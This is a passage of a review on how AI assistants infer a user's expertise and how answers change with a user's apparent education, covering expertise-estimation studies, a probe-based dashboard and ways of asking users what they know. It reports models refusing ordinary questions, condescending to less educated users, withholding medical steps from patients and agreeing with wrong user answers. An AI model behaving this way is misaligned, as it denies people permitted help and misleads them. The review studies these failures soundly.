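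A longer history doesn't seem to solve the problem. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models several years of a group's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The models picked out technical terms and estimated how well each person knew them, and 27 people rated themselves on the same terms from 0 to 100. The models' estimates differed from the self-ratings by an average of 21 to 33 points. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 if the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale. Estimates tended to be poor for people with very few messages, but beyond a certain minimum, more messages did not reliably help.

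The instructions in the Slack study may have added to the error. They told the models to use the lowest level, "unknown", when there was "insufficient evidence of knowledge". Someone who mentions a subject briefly because they already know it well could therefore get the same score as someone who knows nothing about it.

ProfiLLM appears to do much better, cutting its average error by 55–65% after a single message in tests with simulated users. A language model played each user, with instructions to write to match an assigned level of knowledge, and the researchers discarded conversations that another model rated as unconvincing. This removed many of the hardest cases, people whose writing doesn't match what they know.

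### ExPerT: combining text with typing

Park and colleagues collected 1,270 questions from 40 students, who used a chatbot to research assigned topics in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending each question, the student rated their own expertise on it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The chatbot recorded how long the student held down each key, the time between keystrokes, typing speed and use of the backspace key.

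ExPerT gives a language model the question, a word-by-word summary of how the student typed it, and ten other questions by the same student with the student's own ratings. The model starts from the student's usual level and normally moves up or down by at most one level, depending on the question. Hesitation over technical terms can lower the estimate, but fluent typing alone can't raise it.

In one case, a student who claimed expert knowledge asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two ways of scheduling tasks on a computer. The model classified the student as a novice based on the text alone, as "proficient" (one level below expert) based on the typing alone, and as "expert" based on both.

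Across all questions, ExPerT's estimates differed from the students' ratings by an average of 0.40 levels. The error was 0.49 with text alone and 0.79 with typing alone, so adding typing to text made the estimates more accurate.

The headline result, a 66% lower error than the strongest earlier method, is less informative. That method's average error was 1.16 levels, but always answering "novice" would have given 0.95, because students rated themselves as novices on about half the questions. ExPerT also had ten of the student's own ratings, which the earlier method lacked. A comparison with a program that always predicts the student's usual rating would be fairer, but Park and colleagues don't report one.

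ExPerT was also much better at recognising novices than experts. It got an F1 score of 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The expert score is quite uncertain because only 45 questions came from self-rated experts.

The typing evidence depended partly on laboratory conditions. Students could not copy and paste, so novices who wanted to use technical phrases from the task sheet had to type them out. One novice pressed backspace 39 times while typing "accounting", and ExPerT counted this as hesitation. At home, the same student could have pasted the phrase, leaving no typing to analyse. Typing habits also differ between people, and ExPerT did worse when its ten examples came from other students. For a new user, the examples would have to come from other people.

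### Whether inferred expertise makes answers better

In the original sessions, students gave answers an average of 4.36 out of 5 for satisfaction when the chatbot used their self-rated expertise, and 3.71 when it didn't. Sixteen students later returned to rate new answers to 522 of their questions:

| Expertise given to the chatbot | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.59 |
| Inferred by ExPerT | 3.98 |
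| Reported by the student | 4.01 |

Inferred expertise therefore kept about nine-tenths of the gain, and chance could explain the small difference. The result is encouraging, but ExPerT still needed each student to rate ten questions first.

The gain may not have come from getting the level right. The chatbot's instructions described how to write for a reader at the given level, and the comparison answers had no such guidance, so the guidance itself could have produced the gain. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a third kind of answer, written for a deliberately wrong level. This possibility is worth testing because the small tutoring models in *MisconceptDialogue* did as well with a wrong diagnosis as with the right one.

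Within a session, some students also raised their self-ratings as they became more familiar with a topic, while others lowered them when they met an unfamiliar concept. Self-ratings differed between subtopics of the same subject too. An assistant that stores one level for "chemistry" would often misjudge the student's level on the next question, even if the student had reported it honestly an hour earlier.

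Self-ratings were more informative here than in the shopping study. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, self-rated novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, while students in the top two levels averaged over 7. One likely reason is that the students rated themselves on the topic they had just researched, which the quiz also covered.

### Why a difference between groups doesn't classify one user

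Li and colleagues compared 781 questions from intermediate users with 417 from experts. A language model scored each question 0 for novice, 1 for intermediate or 2 for expert. The averages were 0.43 for intermediates and 0.53 for experts, so even the average expert question was rated about halfway between novice and intermediate.

The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that their signals effectively distinguish the two groups. But significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. The usual test calculates

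t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. A result counts as significant when t is above about 2. With 781 and 417 questions, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations is enough. With ten questions in each group, the gap would have to be about 0.9.

The significance level that Li and colleagues report implies a gap of 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations. The table shows what gaps of different sizes mean for a single question, assuming groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores.

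| Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a random expert's question scores higher than a random intermediate's | Questions classified correctly, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 76% | 69% |
| 2.56 | 96% | 90% |

The gaps between the groups in the Adobe data are so small that the model's score is barely better than a coin toss for deciding whether one question came from an expert. Collecting more questions would make the difference between the groups more certain, but not larger.

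Collecting more questions from the same user should help somewhat, because it averages out one-off errors, such as those caused by a hurried message. It can't remove errors that have a lasting cause, such as a terse style or writing in a second language. This may be why longer Slack histories did not reliably improve the estimates.

### When novices write like experts

Li and colleagues also ran a small trial in which people took a timed test on the software. Each person answered two sets of eight questions, one with the ordinary assistant and one with a version adapted to their expertise. The adapted version gave novices more explanation and experts shorter, more technical answers. The researchers set each person's level beforehand, based on their job and experience, so the assistant did not infer it.

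The table gives average scores on the questions where people used the assistant.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49% | 56% |
| Four intermediates | 56% | 51% |
| Four experts | 68% | 74% |

Each set had at most eight questions per person, so each of these changes amounts to three questions or fewer across the whole group. The trial is too small to establish that adaptation helped novices and experts or hurt intermediates.

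The questions people sent to the assistant are more revealing. The researchers had asked them not to copy from the test, but novices often did so anyway, perhaps because they didn't know how to break the problem down. This reversed the signals:

| | Everyday use: intermediates | Everyday use: experts | Test: novices | Test: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-judged expertise (0–2) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
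| Length in words | 9.7 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 10.8 |
| Jargon terms | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 1.22 |

If an assistant had learned from everyday use that experts write longer questions with more jargon, it would have mistaken the novices for experts. It would then have given its shortest and most technical answers to the people who most needed an explanation. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with students who paste in homework and employees who paste in error messages.

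### What a wrong level costs

Help that benefits novices can hinder people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A novice needs a worked example or a list of steps because too much is new at once. Someone who already knows the steps still has to read them and check them against their own method, which takes attention from the harder parts of the problem.

The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, more support helped learners with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations and set back those with a lot by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

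The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* notes that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task. An experienced accountant can be a novice at the calculation they are asking about, so an assistant that infers their profession from their vocabulary may give them too little help.

We can use these effect sizes to estimate roughly how accurate an assistant must be before adapting is worthwhile. Suppose half its users have little prior knowledge and half have a lot, and both effects are the same in chat as in lessons. The gains below are relative to giving nobody extra support.

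| Who gets extra support | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.04 |
| Users classified as novices, 54% accuracy | 0.04 |
| Users classified as novices, 90% accuracy | 0.21 |
| Users classified as novices, perfect accuracy | 0.25 |

The Adobe gap would allow an accuracy of at most 54%, and at that level, adapting answers to the user's inferred expertise is no better than giving everyone the same detailed answer. An assistant with such a weak estimate would do better to give a short answer followed by the steps, or to ask the user what they already know.

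Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to these problems. In the Copilot conversations, users seemed less satisfied when the assistant answered at a lower level of expertise than their messages suggested. But this explained only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction, and a language model estimated both expertise and satisfaction. Users at every level also tended to be more satisfied with expert-level answers. If the expertise reversal effect applies, some novices may have liked answers that taught them little.

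The best answer for a user also depends on how much time they have. During the timed test at Adobe, people found the adapted assistant's answers slightly harder to understand than the ordinary ones. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they judged the adapted answer easier to understand in about 12 of 14 comparisons. Their expertise had presumably changed little, but they had time to read the longer explanations.

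Even a correct estimate helps only if the assistant can write for that level. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain things to readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Human raters matched its explanations to the intended level only about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers picked from the web. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be for high-school readers, whatever the intended level. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. Telling a model the user's level can also change whether its answer is correct.

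## How answers change with a user's apparent education or expertise

An assistant's estimate of its user's level can affect both the wording and the content of its answers. Suppose a patient asks how to come off a drug that causes withdrawal symptoms. The assistant might explain the same dosing schedule in plainer words than it would use with a doctor. But it might also get a dose wrong, leave out a step or refuse to answer, which would leave the patient worse informed than the doctor.

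### Wrong answers and refusals in 2024

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short self-description from an invented user. The descriptions varied in education, English proficiency and country. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another was a Russian villager who fishes and repairs old cars. The models also answered every question without a description.

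The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions that each model got right in the experiment that best isolates education. For each country, the two descriptions differed in schooling but had the same hobbies and very similar language.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
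| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian but only 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4's score hardly changed here, though it fell two or three points with another set of less educated users. Llama did almost as badly for the more educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so education can't explain most of its drop. The extra text alone may have lowered its score.

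The second set of questions, TruthfulQA, targets common misconceptions. Claude's score fell from 78% to 66% for the less educated Iranian user, while Llama did slightly better with every user description in this experiment than with none. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that all three models underperform for less educated users and for people with weaker English. Claude's results fit that conclusion well, but the evidence for the other two models varies with the questions and user descriptions.

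Across both sets of questions, Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for more educated foreigners. The other two models refused at most 2% of the time for any group. Refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, so part of Claude's lower accuracy came from answers it withheld. For example, Claude declined to tell the Russian villager which type of bomb releases far more of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing. With no description of the user, it answered "nuclear".

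When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In some replies, Claude said a question was too technical for someone from a small village. In others, it seemed to speak as the villager. When asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt put a description of the user directly before the question without saying whom it described, so Claude may have taken it as a role to play. The answer was useless either way, but a developer would fix condescension differently from mistaken role-play.

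### What has changed in newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with six models and five sets of factual questions.

The differences were smaller in the more advanced models. On questions about medical research, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 41% of the time for users described as advanced readers and 31% for those described as basic readers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 52% and 51%, but it still scored 5 points lower for basic readers on graduate-level science. On four of the five question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored slightly lower for users with high apparent authority in the subject than for those with low apparent authority.

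Other descriptions still had large effects. On short questions about obscure facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 32% to about 15% when the description presented the user as very skeptical or very credulous.

Akpinar and colleagues also examined 2,000 cases where an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it didn't know something. For example, when a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question was unrelated to the user's background, but it named the inventor when the question came without the description. The model answered as if it were the user in only 35 cases, so role confusion may explain less of Claude's earlier behaviour than the village examples suggest.

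An instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant reduced the problem. An unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the obscure facts by 22% of its original value without the instruction, and by 0.3% with it. The other results above come from tests that included this instruction, so the effects would probably be larger without it.

Models still withhold some medical information from patients. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave out medical help that people need. It covers six frontier models and 60 clinical scenarios, 22 of which come in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports that the five models compared on both versions gave doctors more complete guidance. When the right clinical step conflicted with safety training, the models included it 13.1 percentage points less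 often for patients than for doctors. A lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, because the same models gave the information to doctors.

### Whether models agree more with experts

Apparent expertise could also affect whether an assistant corrects a user's mistake. Sycophancy is when a model agrees with a user against the evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models four-option exam questions together with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Random guessing would match the user's answer 25% of the time, so deference doesn't explain all of this agreement.

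Claiming expertise made little difference to how often models agreed with users. Wang and colleagues report a gap of at most 4.4 percentage points between levels of claimed expertise in any model, but their own results show a larger gap for one model, Pythia, which agreed with beginners 51.3% of the time and with experts 58.5% of the time. The other six models agreed slightly less with experts than with beginners, so the models did not generally defer to experts.

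Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about this. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that models generally gave in more often when a wrong suggestion had more authority behind it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that a user profile did not systematically increase agreement with wrong answers. Their designs differ in several ways:

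| | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven small open models | Seven, including GPT-5.4 | Nine, including Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Information given | The user's claimed level in the subject | An outside expert supports the answer | The user's age, education, income and personality |
| When the wrong answer arrives | With the question | After the model has answered | With the question |
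| Subjects | 57 academic subjects | Medicine, economics and business | Law and philosophy |

Guo and colleagues wrote in the prompt that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had reviewed the question. They call this "perceived user expertise", although the expert was not the user. In Kelley and Riedl's study, users had random profiles and claimed no expertise. The wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points with or without a profile.

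Stated expertise appears to affect models differently when it belongs to a third person rather than the user. When Wang and colleagues attributed the wrong opinion to someone else, Llama 3.1 agreed with a beginner 24% of the time and with an expert 35%. Qwen2.5 showed a similar rise. Both models could evidently tell a beginner from an expert in this setting, although the paper concludes that models fail to represent expertise internally.

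*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared both kinds of claim in 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions. Whether users called themselves experts changed average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. A wrong answer from an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with asking the question alone. Writing "we think the answer is X" lowered it by 29 points, though this wording may have led the model to continue the user's story instead of answering independently.

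A model is sometimes right to give more weight to an expert's answer. Suppose beginners choose the right one of four answers 40% of the time and experts 90%, with their errors spread evenly over the other three. An expert's choice then favours that answer over any other by 27 to 1, and a beginner's by 2 to 1. If the model gives its own answer an 80% chance and the user's answer 6.7%, it should switch for the expert, because 6.7 × 27 is about 180, which is more than 80. It should not switch for the beginner, because 6.7 × 2 is about 13. If the model is 95% sure of its own answer, it should keep that answer in both cases. The 27 to 1 ratio would be lower if the model were unsure whether the user was an expert.

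Models are more likely to switch to a suggested answer when they are uncertain. Guo and colleagues asked each question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to a wrong suggestion 5.5% of the time when certain and 21.9% when uncertain. Because every suggestion was wrong, the study can't distinguish a model that weighs expert opinion sensibly from one that defers too much, though switching when certain is hard to defend.

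A profile can also make a model warmer without making it more agreeable. When Kelley and Riedl asked for personal advice, a judging model rated the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. In debates, however, personalised answers were more open to the user's opinion. An assistant's tone therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will correct a mistake.

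### Invented users and real ones

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented users are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people describe their hobbies before asking a science question. The setup is less artificial for assistants with a memory feature, which can bring personal details from earlier conversations into a new one.

Invented lay users can also sound too expert. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses stereotyped lay patients to test medical sycophancy, but some suggest diagnoses such as "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". A model could reasonably mistake such a patient for a doctor.

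Models respond differently to how a user writes than to an identity the user states. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models asked about an American politician convicted of corruption answered more bluntly when the question was in African American English or Singlish than when the user only stated that they were Black or Singaporean. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer identity from stereotyped cues, and for some groups continue to do so after the user states a different identity. A self-description may therefore fail to correct a wrong inference.

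Other researchers change the English itself. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used a program to rewrite exam questions as beginners from eight language backgrounds might phrase them. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 86% to between 69% and 74%. That is a large drop for a fairly recent model, but it may have happened because rewriting technical questions in beginner's English removed information needed to answer them, not because GPT-5.2 gives worse answers to people who seem to be weaker English speakers. Severe typing errors, which leave the original wording partly visible, lowered accuracy only to 81%.

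Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied the fluency of real users' requests for writing help. Across 34 open-weight models, the least fluent requests received substantially worse answers. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and rhetoric, though they didn't copy misspellings. Matching a user's level is a mistake in this setting, because someone who asks for help with a job application may need better English than their own.

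These experiments show that a description of the user or the user's way of writing can change an answer, but not how often real users get worse answers, because none of the experiments had real users ask the questions and then checked the replies for accuracy.

### Adapting the explanation without losing the facts

There is a good case for adapting more than vocabulary to a user's expertise. Steps that help a novice can get in an expert's way, which is known as the expertise reversal effect, and leaving them out changes an answer's content as well as its style. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. A complete answer is of little use to a patient who can't follow it, though some questions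 may need difficult answers.

The same ratings support keeping accuracy constant for all users. Physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while laypeople rated all three favourably, so users with little knowledge are unlikely to notice when an assistant gives them a worse answer. Withholding information from people who don't claim to be doctors also offers little protection, because anyone can make that claim, and it mainly penalises honest patients.

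Akpinar and colleagues argue that an assistant may adapt phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. This rule works for a question like who invented the hovercraft, which has the same answer for everyone. The rule needs an exception when a detail about the user affects the right answer, as age or pregnancy can affect a drug dose. Education doesn't affect the dose, so it should affect only how the assistant explains it. When shortening an answer, an assistant could cut background that doesn't affect what the user should do, but keep any warning or step that does.

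*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a way to apply this rule. The system removes irrelevant personal details from the question, determines the content of the answer, and only then adapts the presentation to the user. Tests on Llama 3.3 70B suggest that identity cues change the answer the model gives but leave its underlying knowledge largely intact, so the correct content should usually be recoverable. Adapting the presentation could still lose some of that content, for example by dropping a warning to simplify the answer.

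Developers can look for such losses by sending the same question with different user descriptions and comparing the facts in the answers. They can't safely leave the comparison to another model's general impression. In *IatroBench*, the main automated judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the answers where a more structured evaluation found one. Before the test, developers could list the facts that every answer must contain, which would make omissions easier to catch.

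## Asking users what they know and showing them the estimate

A user who gets an answer at the wrong level usually can't find out why, because the assistant doesn't show its estimate of what they know. The assistant could show the estimate and let the user correct it, or it could ask questions to improve the estimate before answering. Tutoring systems have tried both. IDEBUGGY chose subtraction problems that would distinguish between the remaining diagnoses of a student's errors, and in the 1990s other designers began letting learners read the system's record of what they knew.

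### Letting learners see and dispute the record

An open learner model is a student model that the learner can see. In *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, Bull and Kay (2013) list eleven reasons for opening a model to learners. Learners' corrections can make the model more accurate, reading it can prompt them to think about what they don't know, and people arguably have a right to see information stored about them.

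The simplest display is a skill meter like the one in the Cognitive Tutors. OLMlets, a quiz program for university courses, adds short statements of possible misconceptions, such as "You may believe that denominators are added when adding fractions". A display can distort the evidence behind the estimate, as may have happened when students using the Lisp tutor chose an operator by looking at the skill meter's ticks.

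*Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes Mr Collins, a language-learning program that negotiated the contents of its student model with the learner. For each type of sentence, Mr Collins displayed its estimate of the learner's knowledge beside the learner's confidence. Either side could challenge the other's figure, give evidence or propose a compromise. For example, a learner might report having forgotten a rule since the last session, and the program could respond with a short test.

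STyLE-OLM extended this to arguments about the subject itself. In one exchange, a learner of financial vocabulary claimed that capital markets deal in short-term investments. When STyLE-OLM asked why, the learner said that capital markets deal in treasury bills, which are short-term investments. The learner then checked both parts of that argument with the program, found that treasury bills are short-term investments but capital markets don't deal in them, and withdrew the original claim. STyLE-OLM had noted a possible misconception but left it out of the final record, which a program that only marked answers would have had no reason to do.

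Not every dispute ends in agreement, and designers have chosen different rules for those that don't. Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models*, describes four:

| System | What happens if the dispute continues |
|---|---|
| Mr Collins | The record keeps both views |
| xOLM | The learner's challenge succeeds |
| EER-Tutor | The program decides, based on the learner's answers to extra questions |
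| EI-OSM | A teacher decides |

### How well learners judge themselves

The choice of rule matters because learners can be wrong about what they know. In a study of 110 children aged 10 to 12, those using the program VisMod tended to raise their recorded level rather than lower it. Some may have been correcting an underestimate. But under xOLM's rule, an overconfident child could add a false claim directly to the record, while EER-Tutor would first ask the child to demonstrate the skill.

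Seeing a program's estimate of their knowledge seems to help learners judge themselves. CALMsystem showed 25 children aged 10 and 11 its estimates of their knowledge of science topics, using faces that smiled to different degrees, and let some of them discuss the estimates with a chatbot. Both groups assessed themselves more accurately afterwards, and the group with the chatbot improved significantly more. *CALMsystem* (2008) also reports fewer disagreements between the children and the program. This is a good result only if the program's estimates were accurate, because a child who adopts the displayed estimate will also stop disagreeing with it.

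Some evidence suggests that showing learners the estimate also improves learning. Bull and Kay report that skill meters in SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, significantly improved learning, especially for weaker students, and helped students choose more suitable problems. Bull cites work in which researchers deliberately put errors into learners' records. Learners who could edit their records made them more accurate, though planted errors may be easier to notice than a tutor's own.

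Most of this evidence comes from small studies. Nine learners tested Mr Collins, seven tested STyLE-OLM and 11 tested EER-Tutor's discussions. In a literature review, Bodily, Kay and colleagues found that 76% of papers on open learner models reported an evaluation, so the field mainly lacks large studies.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's estimate

A chatbot's estimate of the user is implicit in the activity of a neural network, so there is no skill meter for the user to open. Asking the chatbot for its estimate isn't reliable, since language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read the estimate from the network instead. Their program, TalkTuner, worked with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta.

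They began by having language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To the end of each conversation they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the education of this user is", and recorded the network's internal activity at that point as a list of 5,120 numbers. They then trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, for each category. A probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

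p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the network's numbers, the w's are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

Those figures may not carry over to real users. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the invented conversations, it couldn't reliably determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. The education probe may therefore have learned how language models write when they play someone with little schooling.

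The dashboard shows the estimates beside the chat, and the user can click an arrow to change one. TalkTuner then adds a multiple of a probe's weights to the network's activations while the chatbot writes its answer. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to make these changes and tested them on 30 questions per trait. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the estimate pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 matched the two answers to the right estimates 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

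The estimate affects the content of the answers, not only their style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of their age group, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been correct at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women.

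The estimates were also less accurate for women than for men, at 59% and 70% across all turns. But even when the estimate is wrong, the dashboard can correctly show what the chatbot has inferred about the user. Someone trying to understand a strange answer will find that more useful than a correct estimate. For example, the dashboard showed that one man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had classified him as female.

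Participants liked the display and the controls, rating their desire for them 6.1 and 6.0 out of 7. They also found problems the researchers had not expected. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three noticed more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimate of them was correct. This is only partly sensible, because a correct estimate can still lead to a stereotyped answer.

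*Reading Between the Prompts*, published a year later, found that stating one's identity doesn't always correct a model's inference, which strengthens the case for a control of this kind. But a control that acts on the network's internal numbers needs access to them, so for most commercial assistants only the developer could offer it.

The dashboard also does not estimate the user's knowledge of the topic, the trait that matters most for an explanation. Someone with a doctorate in computer science may know nothing about quantum physics, and the dashboard would not show this even if it correctly estimated their education as "college and beyond."

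### Asking before answering

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, have the assistant find out what the user knows about the particular question. Their method, PASSING, first drafts an answer and lists the concepts a reader would need to understand it. It then asks the user about some of them and uses the reply to fill in a record with five entries:

- what the user knows, and whether they can apply it
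- whether they rely on general rules or on experience of similar situations
- how they separate important information from the rest
- whether they reason step by step or decide intuitively
- how personally responsible they feel for the outcome

PASSING stops asking questions when the record is full or it reaches a turn limit. It then places the user on a five-level scale from novice to expert and writes an answer for that level. It needed only 1.2 turns of questions on average, which is a light burden on the user, but one or two replies usually had to supply all five entries. It's hard to see how a reply about quantum physics could reveal much about someone's sense of responsibility.

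PASSING uses 13 strategies for what to ask and eight for how to ask it. Language models worked these out from practice conversations with simulated users. Some of these users could refuse to answer, so the strategies had to include ways of asking that people would tolerate.

The table shows how often PASSING identified the right level when it ran on GPT-4o. The users' questions came from exams.

| Evidence | Hard questions from 14 academic subjects | School science questions |
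|---|---|---|
| The user's question alone, without PASSING | 16% | 20% |
| Replies from simulated users | 77% | 87% |
| Replies from students playing a role | 69% | 77% |

Cao and Huang describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but PASSING was almost certain to do better in this comparison. Users at every level sent exam questions in the same wording, so the question contained no information about the sender's level. With five equally common levels, any method that uses only the question will be right about 20% of the time. The result confirms that a question alone is not enough to infer a user's level, but it doesn't show that PASSING is better than other ways of asking users what they know.

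The simulated users make the 77% and 87% hard to interpret. GPT-4o Mini played each user from a profile that listed which concepts the user knew and described a typical person at that level. These descriptions covered the same five points as PASSING's record. A novice's profile, for instance, specified step-by-step reasoning and little sense of responsibility. PASSING was therefore partly recovering traits that GPT-4o Mini had been told to act out.

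The human test had the same weakness. Ten graduate students in computer science and AI each played users at all five levels, using the same descriptions and a list of concepts they were supposed to know, so the test didn't measure anyone's actual expertise. Even so, PASSING was less accurate with the students than with the simulated users, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its accuracy fell to 56% on the school science questions.

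With better estimates, the simulated users found the answers only slightly more understandable. Their average rating on the academic questions rose from 3.69 to 3.83 out of 5. The students rated PASSING much higher than a method that asked no questions (4.62 against 3.41), but they would have noticed which assistant had questioned them.

### What people leave out of their questions

A medical trial shows better what real people tell an assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with symptoms such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use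 at home.

When the models received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Compared with these participants, people in the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and were about as likely to choose the right course of action.

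The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the participant never did. The participants had the full description in front of them, so they probably left symptoms out because they didn't know which ones mattered. Knowing which symptoms matter is part of medical expertise, so a doctor interviews the patient to find them.

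But missing information explains only part of the failure. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below their score with the full description. Participants included one in their final answers even less often, by at least another 34 points. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance. Asking more questions would help the models identify relevant conditions, but clearer answers are needed to help participants choose the right ones.

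The data come from 2024, and newer models may well ask better questions. The trial's comparison with simulated patients is less likely to become outdated. When language models played the participants, they named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. An assistant that successfully questions simulated users, as PASSING does, may therefore fail to get the same information from real ones, so it still needs to be tested with them.

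### When a question is worth asking

Every question delays the answer, so the assistant should ask only when the user's reply could change what it writes. It can say who invented the hovercraft without asking anything. If someone wants to stop taking a drug, it should first ask about the dose and how long they have taken it, because the safe schedule depends on both.

The benefit of knowing a user's expertise is smaller but not negligible. The earlier estimate from teaching studies implies that learning improves by about 0.047 standard deviations for each ten-percentage-point gain in accuracy at telling novices from experts. A question that raised accuracy from 54% to 80% would add about 0.12 standard deviations. That might justify asking one question when a user wants to learn a subject, but probably not when they want a quick result.

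The wording of the question also matters, as human tutors found with "Do you understand?" If ransomware has locked a user's files, asking "What have you tried so far?" will probably reveal more about what they know than asking them to rate their knowledge from 1 to 5. The reply may also contain facts that the assistant needs, whatever the user's level.

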